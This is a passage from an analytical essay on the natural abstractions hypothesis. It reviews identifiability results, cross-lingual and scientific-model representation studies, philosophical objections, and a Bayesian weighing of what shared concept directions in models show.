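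Without some restriction on the hidden states, even identical predictions do not imply a common structure. Cifuentes gives a simple interface whose transducers have no common simplified form, even an approximate one. This remains true if the interfaces are allowed to differ slightly.

The most encouraging result is that the smallest linear transducer for an interface is unique up to an invertible linear map, which is the same freedom that linear identifiability leaves. A linear transducer's state is a vector. Each combination of action and output multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, and a weighted sum of the vector's entries gives the probability of the sequence so far. The smallest transducer has as many dimensions as the rank of a table with a row for every possible history and a column for every possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of the history followed by the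 continuation.

Cifuentes proves that if the rank is finite and a second interface lies within a small distance ε of the first, a linear map takes the second interface's smallest transducer to the first's with an error of at most 2Γε. The number Γ depends only on the first interface and on a choice of rows and columns from its table. If Γ were 50 and ε were 0.001, the error would be at most 0.1. This is close to the kind of theorem step 5 needs, because it gives a linear map even when the distributions differ.

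However, the closeness condition is very strict. It uses the largest total variation distance over sequences of any length, so small differences accumulate. Two coins that land heads 50% and 51% of the time are as far apart as possible by this measure, because a long enough series of flips reveals which coin produced it. Two real corpora with slightly different word frequencies would fail the condition for the same reason.

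Cifuentes also studies predictive transducers, whose states contain no information about the future that the past outputs and actions don't already provide. Earlier experiments found such structure inside transformers. A rare event can make the states of two such systems differ greatly even when their interfaces nearly match. Suppose two systems normally output random digits, but one time in a thousand the first outputs only zeros from the second step on, while the second outputs only ones. Their interfaces differ by at most 0.001, yet the states they enter after the rare event have nothing in common. Cifuentes proves that the distance between interfaces can shrink toward zero while the mismatch between states stays at one half or more.

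Comparing the interfaces after every possible history, however rare, can exclude such cases. If they always differ by at most ε, and ε is less than half the smallest gap between any two states of the first transducer, then the states match with an error of at most ε. In one of Cifuentes's examples, a three-state system, the smallest gap is 1/6, so the result holds for ε below 1/12. Nielsen and colleagues similarly concluded that language models' vectors need not be similar unless the models also agree about very unlikely tokens.

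These results extend step 5 only to nearby distributions. They also require both learners to have the same possible actions and outputs, so they don't cover an English model and a Chinese model with different tokens. The results are about transducers, not networks, and Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found a linear transducer inside a modern model. Cifuentes suggests training models on data from a known linear transducer and looking for that transducer inside them.

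### The same architecture with different text

Well-known language models are poorly suited to testing step 5. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that models of this scale can't have fully independent training data, because Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo draw on overlapping collections that include Common Crawl, Wikipedia, books and GitHub. Researchers who want to control the data have to train smaller models themselves.

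In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with the same architecture and varied the share of training examples they had in common from none to all. For language models, they cut a text into 80 equal blocks and divided the blocks between the two models, with some blocks going to both when the data overlapped. Similarity, measured by CKA, rose with the overlap for image classifiers and small language models, on both familiar and unfamiliar test material. But even with no overlap, both models learned from random samples of one source, so their data distributions were nearly the same, and the experiment mainly shows how much seeing the same examples increases similarity.

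In another experiment, each language model learned from up to three collections, such as Shakespeare, children's stories and computer code, and the researchers varied how many collections the two models shared. This changes the distribution itself, and similarity again rose with the overlap. Similarity also rose with the overlap in tasks when image classifiers learned from identical pictures. Two classifiers that both had to recognize shape, digit and color were more alike than a pair in which one learned only shapes and the other only digits. Similarity therefore depends on what models have to predict as well as on what data they see. The models were small and CKA has known weaknesses, but the direction of the effect counts against step 5, because similarity between today's large models partly reflects their shared text and tasks.

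#### Adding a second language

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) come closer to testing concept directions. They trained 40 models with the same architecture and tokenizer, each with 310 million parameters. Some were trained only on English, and others on English together with Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. To compare two models, they fitted a rotation on 3,000 common English words and tested it on 1,000 other English concepts.

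The test used 50 contrasts, such as white against red or individualism against collectivism. For each contrast, the researchers drew a direction from one word to the other in both models and recorded where a concept such as "wedding dress" fell along it. They averaged the differences in position between the two models, then subtracted the average difference between English-only models with different random starts. A positive result means the second language changed the positions more than chance variation in training does.

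The result was positive in all 32 comparisons (eight languages under four conditions). When both models had seen the same amount of English, the median excess was 0.16 with the same English documents and 0.18 with no English documents in common. When both had the same total amount of training, which meant the bilingual model had seen only half as much English, the medians were 0.53 and 0.32. The differences appeared at the first checkpoint and were largest in the middle layers. A more flexible linear map did not remove them.

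We would expect this from the example of the king and queen. Even if the English text stays the same, as the world does, other text in the training data shifts where English concepts lie along a direction. The excess disagreement about a concept's 25 nearest neighbors was only about 0.015, so the second language moved related concepts along the contrasts but mostly left them near each other.

Mukherjee and colleagues chose concepts and contrasts from areas where cultures are likely to differ, such as religion, food, family and government. The natural abstractions hypothesis is more plausible for trees and temperatures than for wedding dresses. The researchers trained only one model on each bilingual combination, and they don't know whether the effect comes from word meaning, co-occurrence or competition between languages for the same parameters. The experiment is good evidence that the position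 of culturally loaded concepts depends on the data, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true of other concepts.

### Many languages in one model

A concept direction that works in many languages would be hard to attribute to English grammar. Researchers have looked for such directions within single multilingual models and across models that each learned one language. The test within a single model is much easier to pass. A multilingual model uses the same parameters for all its languages, so reusing a representation of the past tense saves capacity, and its training text may contain the same sentence in several languages.

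*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features for gender, tense and case in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23, a multilingual model. For most of these concepts, several features had a strong influence in nearly all the languages tested. But the number of languages per feature roughly followed a power law, so many features mattered in only a few languages and a small number mattered in most.

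Even within one model, languages share representations only partly. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) examined a Gemma model that learned facts in two languages, half in each, with 16% of the events described in both. It reports that the model's vectors for statements about Madrid resembled each other more than they resembled vectors for statements about Bern. But among the vectors for statements about Madrid, those from the same language were more alike than those from different languages. The writing system can also matter, and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) concludes that script outweighs linguistic structure.

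These studies show that a network can learn concepts common to many languages when a single training run favors doing so, but they can't show that a network trained only on Chinese would learn the same concepts as one trained only on English.

### Separate models for separate languages

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) carried out this harder test in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. They used the Goldfish models, small transformers each trained on a single language, with separate vocabularies and training text. They gave translations of the same sentences to models of nine languages and computed the CKA between the final layers of each of the 36 pairs.

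On one standard set of sentences, the average similarity was 0.78 for matching translations and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences of one language. Similarity rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. The Goldfish models share a design, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.18 after shuffling.

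Shuffling is a weaker control because it removes not only shared meaning but also other similarities between a sentence and its translation, which usually have similar lengths and often contain the same numbers and names. Shi and colleagues raise this concern about image captions, where a shared dependence on caption length could be mistaken for convergence. When Zhou and colleagues compared individual words, rather than whole sentences, with their translations, CKA fell to 0.38, still far above the shuffled value of 0.03.

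#### Translating and inserting vectors

The researchers next fitted one rotation for each pair of models on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. After rotation, the nearest vector in the second model belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation. A general linear map, which can also stretch the space, reached only 81.4%, although it brought the vectors closer on average. The models therefore seem to share angles to some extent, which is more than identifiability guarantees. Researchers noticed in the 2010s that rotations could translate word embeddings between languages, and this experiment extends that finding to transformers' internal vectors.

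Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the second model could use the rotated vectors. They ran the English model on "The capital of France is" and copied its vectors at the end of the word "France". They then rotated these vectors and inserted them into the German model as it processed a German sentence about another country's capital. This made the German model more likely to answer "Paris" in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for vectors taken from the German model itself and about half for random vectors with similar statistics. When the target language was French, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese, the success rate was at least 66%.

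This is strong evidence for a shared representation, because the rotation came from whole sentences and the researchers never adjusted it for countries or capitals. It also worked better than random vectors for six other factual relations between English and German, though the advantage was clear for only about three. Zhou and colleagues describe the effect as flipping the German model's prediction, but their measure counts any increase in the answer's probability, even if the answer doesn't become the most likely one. They also chose the starting layer for each language to get the best separation from the controls.

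*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) used separate BERT models for English, Chinese and French, and found that their embeddings had a common internal structure. It then used each model to predict the brain activity of people listening to a translation of the same story in their own language. The results suggest that listeners in different languages partly share a representation of the story's content, and that the models capture some of it. This is relevant to the human-compatibility part of Wentworth's hypothesis, but using a single story guaranteed that much of the content would be shared.

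### Which conventions the agreement rules out

The narrow form of the objection from linguistic convention attributes concept directions to the rules of one language. English forms "easiest" with an ending, while French uses separate words, and Chinese and Japanese don't share an alphabet with either. If models trained on these languages agree, English spelling or grammar can't be the reason. Zhou and colleagues' experiments are good evidence against the narrow objection, at least for the broad arrangement of sentences and for facts such as capital cities.

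Grammar still seems to contribute. Models trained on related languages were more similar: CKA was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. The syntactic distance between two languages also predicted their models' similarity better than the models' quality did (correlations of −0.64 and −0.43). But the whole gap can't be attributed to grammar, because syntactic distance is also a proxy for cultural distance. Speakers of closely related languages often live near each other, read the same authors and write about the same events.

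A broader version of the objection remains, because writers in every language share some habits, such as writing more about capitals than villages and more about people than beetles. If these habits shape the word statistics, models of any two languages will learn them, and comparing human languages can't distinguish their effects from the structure of the world.

Translation could also make models trained on different languages agree. Books, news reports and encyclopedia articles appear in many languages, often as versions of one original. Zhou and colleagues checked their non-English training text for English and found at most 0.1%. This rules out one kind of contamination, but the check would not detect a German translation of an English article. The models' training sets may therefore contain many of the same statements in the same order, even though they have no documents in common.

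The test sentences also make agreement more likely. Each has a translation in every language compared, so the sentences are unlikely to include a concept that one language expresses easily and another lacks. The results of Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that disagreement is easier to find among concepts whose associations vary between cultures.

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* used training sets with identical facts and varied only how many events appeared in both languages. The same design, applied to two separate models, could separate translation from the other explanations. If a rotation still transferred facts between the models when no event appeared in both training sets, translated text could not be the reason. Habits common to all writers would be harder to exclude, because every large body of text comes from people who share them.

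### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models are trained on data other than human writing. Interatomic potentials are networks trained on physical simulations to predict the energy of a group of atoms, and the forces between them, from the atoms' positions. Other networks take molecules as strings of characters or proteins as sequences of amino acids as input. If these models learn similar representations, the similarity is unlikely to come from English grammar or from the topics journalists choose to cover.

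Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Their main measure was a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs close to each other in both models. Models with the same type of input were strongly aligned. Models that take strings as input also aligned with interatomic potentials, more closely than the best reported pairs of language and vision models. For proteins, the alignment between sequence models and structure models was almost twice as high again.

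The string result is less surprising than it sounds because a string specifies which atoms bond to which, and the small molecules in the test were close to their lowest-energy shapes. Edamadaka and colleagues point out that the bonds in such molecules contain most of the relevant information about the atoms' positions. The two kinds of model therefore received nearly the same information in different forms, whereas a picture and its caption usually have less in common.

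The study also tested general language models by giving them molecules as strings. Their vectors aligned strongly with those of chemistry models that read strings, and both groups aligned about equally well with the interatomic potentials. The alignment with the potentials appears to be what step 5 predicts, since the language models learned mostly from internet text and the potentials from simulated physics. But it might not depend on training, because similar strings usually describe similar molecules, and even an untrained language model might give similar strings similar vectors. The study didn't test this, since its untrained controls were all models of atom positions.

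#### Convergence with performance, and the role of training data

The claim of convergence is based on the finding that models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately were also more similar to the best model, UMA Medium. However, the test materials came from OMat24, a large collection of simulated materials that UMA Medium and many of the other accurate models were trained on. Models trained on OMat24 would be expected to predict its energies well and to resemble each other. The trend also held within families of models, which is better evidence because the larger models in a family were closer to UMA Medium even though the training data was the same.

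Other results in the same study suggest more directly that training data affects how similar models are. On familiar materials, two models with different architectures and the same training set were more alike than two models with the same architecture and different training sets. According to the abstract, models trained on different datasets have highly similar representations of small molecules. But in a second analysis of small molecules, which measured how much of one model's information another model contains, models trained on different datasets often captured non-overlapping information. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that existing datasets are too limited to unify the models' representations.

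MACE-OFF is a possible counterexample to the idea that good models must converge. It predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations aligned weakly with those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a local optimum, a representation that works on a narrow range of molecules, and they note that Orb V3 does much better on a more varied benchmark. But MACE-OFF was also trained on a different dataset, based on a different simulation method, so the weak alignment may only mean that a model can be accurate on its own kind of data without arriving at the common representation.

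#### Shared directions for physical properties

Similarity scores don't show whether two scientific models have corresponding directions. In *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, Stepurko and Laulainen (2026) tested this for two interatomic potentials, ORB-v3 and UMA-S, using 154,875 crystals. They trained a linear predictor of a property on one model's vectors, then applied it to the other model's vectors after transforming them with a learned linear map. The predictor kept most of its accuracy, even though the two models differed in which atoms they placed close together.

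This comparison matches the kind of sharing in the identifiability theorems better than most comparisons of language models do. The models also weren't trained to predict several of the properties, including the band gap (the energy that separates insulators from conductors) and the bulk modulus (resistance to compression). The limitation is again that both models learned from the same dataset, OMat24.

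The vectors add more for some properties than for others. The table compares nonlinear predictors that used only a crystal's chemical composition with predictors that used the models' vectors. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Property | Composition only | ORB-v3 | UMA-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk modulus | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Band gap | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Energy above hull (a measure of instability) | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
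| Crystal system (type of symmetry) | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

A material's elements are almost enough to predict its bulk modulus, so two models could agree about it without having learned much physics. Agreement on the energy above hull is far more informative because composition predicts it poorly and both models capture it well, although it is closely related to the energies they learned to predict. The two models differ considerably on the crystal system.

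Models trained on simulations can also agree because they share a simulation method, much as language models can agree because their training texts share writing habits. Most interatomic potentials are trained on results from density functional theory, an approximate method for calculating how electrons behave. Stepurko and Laulainen note that the usual version underestimates band gaps by roughly 30% to 50%, and that predictors trained on its results reproduce the error. If two such predictors agree on a band gap that is a third too small, their agreement comes from the simulation method and not from the crystal.

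It isn't clear which part of the representation the models share. According to Stepurko and Laulainen, Li and Walsh found in 2026 that seven interatomic potentials agreed substantially on the global organization of chemistry and structure but differed in local neighborhoods. Gröger and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about language and vision models. In Edamadaka and colleagues' study, local and global measures mostly rose and fell together.

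Models can also converge because none of them has learned certain important features. Edamadaka and colleagues tested the models on large molecules unlike most of their training data. Nearly all of them predicted energies poorly, yet by global measures their representations were more alike than on familiar materials. The representations had collapsed to similar descriptions that left out important features of the molecules, and the models now grouped by architecture instead of by training data.

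## Whether convergence shows that a concept belongs to the world

If models trained on very different data did arrive at the same concept directions, the agreement might come from the structure of the world, as the word "natural" implies. It might also come from similarities among the models, or from whatever their training data still have in common, and then it would tell us much less about the world.

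### Similar learners under similar pressures

Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies, although their ancestors were very different. Both needed to move fast through water without wasting energy, and a streamlined shape makes that possible. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that concepts converge in the same way when learners face similar environments and pressures. On this view, convergence is a fact about how learning works, and the concept need not be a feature of the world. Convergence can also depend on accidents of history. Squid, for example, hunt in the same sea as sharks but look nothing like them because they have no spine.

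Limited computation puts pressure on every learner to simplify. An exact physical description of an apple would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but a learner that treats the apple as a single object needs only a few, such as its position and momentum. Other pressures affect only some learners, so the hypothesis predicts more agreement on some concepts than on others. Aliens in our universe should have concepts of arithmetic and geometry, and if they were about our size, they should also have concepts of solid objects and containers. We would expect them to have concepts of chairs, money and promises only if they studied human records. Language models learn from human records, so their agreement about money is weak evidence about what other learners would find.

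One commenter on the essay objects that it never clearly separates concepts that are features of the world from concepts that many learners find useful. A streamlined body is useful because of how water behaves, so its shape carries information about water. This is a good objection where the pressures on learners are close to universal, and the commenter thinks the relevant ones are, namely accurate prediction and economical use of time and memory. But usefulness can also depend on the learner. A bacterium gains almost nothing from a streamlined body, because at its size viscosity matters far more than inertia. The shape that sharks and dolphins share reflects how water affects large, fast swimmers.

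#### Agreement that breaks down

The essay's main example is an image classifier that agrees with people about nearly all ordinary photographs of apples. A change that people barely notice can make the classifier confidently label one of these photographs a toaster. The classifier's concept of an apple therefore differs from the human one, even though the two match on ordinary pictures.

Fort and colleagues, whose work the essay describes, trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once and required consistent answers. An attacker could fool these classifiers only by making changes that people can understand. Turning a cloud into a mountain, for example, meant adding a dark outline and reusing the white of the cloud as snow. The essay concludes that human-like visual concepts are convergent, but only for systems with some constraint of this kind. A believer in natural abstractions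 can reply that real objects stay the same when seen from farther away, so the first classifiers had failed to learn something true. The experiment fits both readings, but it does show that models can agree on ordinary inputs and still have different concepts. Most comparisons of models measure only that agreement.

Number representations provide a similar case in language models. Fu and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on the same data with the same amount of computation. The number vectors of both had equally prominent periodic patterns, yet linear probes could read a number's remainders after division from the transformers but did hardly better than chance on the LSTMs. Networks can also differ when the task has exact mathematical structure. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda in which networks trained to combine the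 elements of mathematical groups learned different representations, even with the same architecture and the same data in the same order.

The essay gives a moral example of why such hidden differences could matter. A model might learn a concept of goodness that matches the human one in every familiar case but diverges from it once a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest. One commenter suggests that human moral ideas are adaptations of a social primate, in which case humans of all cultures might share them while intelligent colony-living insects might not.

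### How different the learners can be

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) goes further and argues that convergence is almost entirely due to similarities among the learners, which must have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera, for example, won't form the concept "blue". Goals also affect which concepts are useful. In a game on a board of 36 black or white squares, a player who scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half has a use for the concept "top half", but a player who scores points for a white rim and a black center does not. With enough such conditions, the hypothesis amounts only to the claim that identical systems learn identical concepts.

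Wentworth's reply in the comments accepts only part of this. He agrees that the learners need mostly the same environment. He thinks different senses only delay convergence, since people cannot see infrared light or radio waves but came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. He does not think the learners need similar goals and constraints, and says that a failure to converge across different goals would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. He does think they need fairly general abilities. Learners with narrower abilities may learn only some of the natural abstractions, but the ones they learn should come from the same discrete set.

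The board game is a weak counterexample for another reason. If the starting color of each square is independent of the others, no part of the board carries information about any other part. Under the theory, the board then has only trivial natural abstractions, so it is unsurprising that the players' concepts follow their goals. Another commenter adds that if both players shared a board, each would need the other's concepts to predict what happens next.

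The condition on ability is more troubling, because a defender could blame any failure to converge on a learner that was too narrow. To prevent this, researchers would have to measure general ability separately and say in advance how much is enough. This excuse is already less convincing for today's language models than for an image classifier with a fixed list of labels. The prediction that abstractions form a discrete set is easier to test. Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that a second language moves English concepts by varying amounts counts somewhat against it, although Chan and colleagues allow for a little blurring around each abstraction.

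### Whether the description determines the concept

Things that are close together in one description can be far apart in another. The colors (128, 127, 127) and (127, 127, 128) are nearly the same gray in red, green and blue values, but they are far apart on a scale of hue because the first is red and the second is blue. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues from such cases that if concepts are clusters, natural concepts require a naturally correct space in which to look for them. The convergent version of the hypothesis requires only that learners' spaces happen to be similar.

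Another commenter replies that research on natural abstractions uses information theory to avoid this problem. If dots on a sheet come from two overlapping sources, and someone stretches and bends the sheet until no clusters are visible, the shortest description of the dots still includes two sources. The same is true after any reversible distortion of the sheet. This reply is sound as far as coordinates are concerned, but natural latents also require dividing the world into separate observables, and a change of description can alter that division.

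Chan and colleagues make this point with two particles that are always on the same side of a line. In a simplified version, both are at +1 or both are at −1, with equal probability. Each position determines the other, so the two observables share one bit of information. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles. The center of mass is +1 or −1 and the distance is always 0, so these two observables share no information. Both descriptions are complete and physicists use both, but only the first contains redundancy.

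Wentworth answers that physical causes act locally, which strongly favors some divisions over others. Mixing the states of five distant regions into one variable makes little sense, and an agent doesn't sense them in that form. Chan and colleagues remain unconvinced, because a center of mass also combines distant things and is a reasonable quantity. Locality does seem a good guide for physical objects, since an observer near one of two particles learns about that particle and not about the average of the two. It helps less with text, because nobody has shown whether the right units are tokens, sentences or whole documents, and each choice could give different natural latents.

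Information theory also doesn't measure how hard it is to translate between two representations. Chan and colleagues point out that one can scramble data with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled data contains the same information, but nobody could recognize the concept in it. Wentworth agrees that the theory of natural abstractions lacked an account of how systems encode abstractions. Evidence from language models helps here, because a linear map is an easy way to translate between two models' representations.

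### The human-scale world

Even if all learners would find the same structure in the same data, the data might cover only a narrow part of the world. Cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see. People decide what to photograph and write about, and most of it is between the size of an insect and the size of a city. A vision model and a language model may represent cars similarly because both learned from the ways people picture and describe cars. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but it would still reflect human choices, since people designed the instruments and chose where to point them. A model trained only on quantum simulations or on the motions of galaxies might not learn the concepts that today's models share.

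#### The argument from thermodynamics

This argument applies even to heat, the usual source of examples for natural abstractions. Boltzmann defined entropy by counting the arrangements of molecules that look the same on a large scale. Because positions and velocities vary continuously, one must divide the possibilities into cells before counting them, and also decide which arrangements look the same. The motions of the molecules determine neither choice. If one calculates entropy from the exact probabilities instead, the entropy of an isolated gas never rises. Temperature also has no single microscopic basis. In a simple gas it reflects the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but radiation also has a temperature and contains no molecules.

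These points count against entropy more than against temperature. Changing the size of the cells only adds a constant to the entropy, which leaves temperature unchanged because temperature depends on how entropy changes with energy. The choice of which arrangements to treat as alike affects entropy more. When two isotopes of argon mix, a chemist who can tell them apart will record a rise in entropy that another chemist will not, but both will read the same temperature. Temperature also applies to very different materials, which arguably counts in favor of the concept, because heat flows from the hotter to the colder whatever they are made of, and a learner who tracked only molecular motion would miss this.

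The dependence on scale is harder to dismiss. Chan and colleagues observe that a gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about the speed long before it could matter in another galaxy. Many of Wentworth's early theorems concerned infinite distances, at which almost no everyday concept would count as natural, and Wentworth agrees that the theory needs to cover finite ones. Natural abstractions are therefore probably natural for learners that interact with the world at a certain scale. This claim is weaker than the original slogan, but it doesn't make the abstractions human inventions, since anything that had to push gears around would need to know how fast they turn.

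Results from human instruments do not always match human expectations either. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider largely because their theory predicted the Higgs boson and they knew where to look for it. They found it, but not the supersymmetric particles that many of them had also expected.

In an online discussion, one researcher replied to the human-scale argument with results from networks that learn which items occur close together in time. A network that could memorize its corpus reached 97% accuracy in training, but nothing it learned carried over to new material. When the corpus was too large to memorize, accuracy was only 43%, but the network sorted unfamiliar novels into coherent groups. Scrambling the order of events removed 95% of the signal. The same approach also worked on gene-expression data, which people don't write. The researcher concluded that convergence isn't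 automatic and that shared data doesn't fully explain it. The memorization result supports the idea that limited capacity pushes learners toward general concepts. The gene result is weaker evidence, because a method can succeed on two kinds of data without finding any concept common to both.

### What a shared direction represents

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between models cannot show what their vectors represent. They rely on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor described in 1987. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog or sees a horse in poor light. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person could never be mistaken. Causes alone also can't determine whether the state represents the dog or the light that reflects off it. Finding the same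 state in a second brain would not resolve either problem. Likewise, two models with matching directions for "dog" might both represent dogs, descriptions of dogs, or just the word.

Landau and Keren take a functional approach, on which a state represents whatever it helps the system respond to successfully. Early versions of the theory required functions to have evolved, but Nicholas Shea's version also allows functions acquired by learning, so it could apply to AI systems. Evidence about how a model uses a direction then matters more than similarity scores. Park and colleagues provided such evidence by adding a vector to a model's embeddings, which caused "queen" to replace "king". But training selects a language model's states for predicting tokens, so one could say that the direction represents only which words are likely. The best reply is that a model often predicts words well by tracking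 what they are about, though whether it does so for a particular concept is an empirical question.

Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance similarity, which Shi and colleagues dispute. Landau and Keren's main argument doesn't depend on this correction, because even perfect similarity wouldn't solve Fodor's problem. They accept a weaker reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations.

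Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, think that models of text, images, sound and brain activity share a structure, but deny that it reveals reality at its most fundamental. English and Portuguese embeddings both place "dragon" near the words for serpents and monsters, though dragons don't exist. Other words, such as "warm" and "cool", describe how things affect us. The same lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold. Some statements only appear to describe the world. A rise from 5°C to 10°C seems to double the temperature, but in Fahrenheit the same rise is from 41 to 50.

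Ramidi and Scharp's last example is Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". In their version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, yet we expect those first observed from 2050 on to be green. The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial, because if one starts with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", the definition of "green" must mention the date instead. Convergence on "green" across models might therefore reflect a shared bias rather than a feature of the world. A common answer is that an instrument can detect green light without a clock, while a grue detector would need one. This gives a physical reason to prefer "green", though it doesn't prove that color is fundamental.

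These arguments are strong against the claim that shared structure is fundamental, but natural abstractions need not be fundamental. Chan and colleagues think that cars, which people invented, are probably natural abstractions in the same way as trees. The dragon example is a more serious objection, because models agree about dragons as a result of people telling similar stories, and a learner that never encountered those stories would have no reason to form the concept. A shared direction for a concept therefore doesn't show that anything fitting the concept exists.

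### What convention leaves unexplained

It would be strange for concepts to work so well if they were arbitrary. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar object is a tree can guess that it has roots and will burn, and most ways of grouping objects would not support such guesses. In the discussion of *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth argues that a system could avoid natural abstractions only by simulating every particle, which would take an enormous amount of computation, or by accepting wrong answers.

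A related argument in philosophy is convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories come ever closer to the truth. The usual objection is that false theories have also made good predictions. Scientists once calculated heat flow successfully by treating heat as a fluid called caloric, which does not exist. But they kept the concept of temperature when they abandoned caloric. Successful predictions support the parts of a theory they depend on, and those parts aren't always obvious beforehand.

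Wentworth cites how quickly children learn words as support for the hypothesis. Chan and colleagues take this as evidence for natural abstractions at least among humans. It is much weaker evidence about other minds, because a child and a parent have similar brains and needs.

Chan and colleagues' example of AlphaZero partly fills this gap. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, so human convention can't have reached it through its training data. Researchers nevertheless found human chess concepts inside it. However, they were looking for human concepts, and AlphaZero played by the same rules as humans and with the same aim of winning. The result is good evidence that the structure of a problem can lead different learners to the same concepts, but it doesn't show how much this depends on their having the same goal.

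Convention and the world can both help explain why models converge on a concept, because word statistics can carry facts about the world. Ramidi and Scharp argue that patterns among things cause the patterns among words, by way of human experience. But patterns in words about dragons arise by the same route, even though dragons don't exist, so one has to examine each concept individually.

### How much shared directions should change one's mind

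Jha and colleagues translated between embedding models without paired examples, and someone asked Wentworth whether this supported the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth replied that it was technically evidence, since it made the hypothesis more probable, but that in practice it should be thought of as "probably irrelevant". He assumes by default that researchers in empirical machine learning papers are not measuring what they think they are.

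Call a concept natural if learners without human data would also arrive at it, and conventional otherwise. A direction shared by two language models can be only weak evidence that a concept is natural. Suppose the models share a direction for the concept in 95% of cases when it is natural and in 90% when it is conventional. By Bayes's rule, finding a shared direction multiplies the prior odds that the concept is natural by the ratio of these probabilities, about 1.06, so even odds become about 51 to 49. It would take 41 independent results of this kind to move from even odds to 9 to 1, and results from models trained on much the same web pages are far from independent. Failing to find a shared direction would be stronger evidence, because the probabilities of that result are 5% and 10%, so even odds would fall to about 33 to 67.

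Wentworth's worry about measurement has a similar effect. Suppose a perfect test would succeed 95% of the time for natural concepts and 30% of the time for conventional ones. If there is an 80% chance that the actual test measures something else and succeeds regardless, its success rates become 99% and 86%. A success would then raise the probability that a concept is natural from 50% to only about 54%, compared with 76% for the perfect test.

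Better evidence comes from observations that would be surprising if the concept were conventional. The probabilities below are guesses, meant only to show that the choice of test matters.

| Observation | Probability if natural | Probability if conventional | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models of English share a direction | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51 to 49 |
| Models of English and Chinese share it, with no translated text in their training data | 0.80 | 0.40 | 67 to 33 |
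| A model of old books that call whales fish groups whales with mammals | 0.50 | 0.10 | 83 to 17 |
| A model of sensor recordings, with no human text or labels, has a matching direction | 0.40 | 0.04 | 91 to 9 |

The observations lower in the table are less likely even for a natural concept, so failing to make them would not refute naturalness. Making them would be informative, because there would be little reason to expect them if the concept were only a convention. In the whale example, the writers call whales fish but report that they have lungs and produce milk. A model that classified whales by those facts instead of by the word "fish" would have found a grouping that the writers' vocabulary didn't supply.

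The questioner then asked Wentworth whether comparing English with another language would be more persuasive. By this reasoning it should be, and Zhou and colleagues' transfer of facts between separately trained English and German models is better evidence than any comparison of two English models. It is still weaker than the evidence in the second row, because the models' training data may have included translations. The models of atoms and molecules are closer to the last row, but many of them learned from the same simulations. The starting odds should also differ between concepts. Few people would give even odds that a learner without human data would need the English superlative, but most would give much better odds for temperature.
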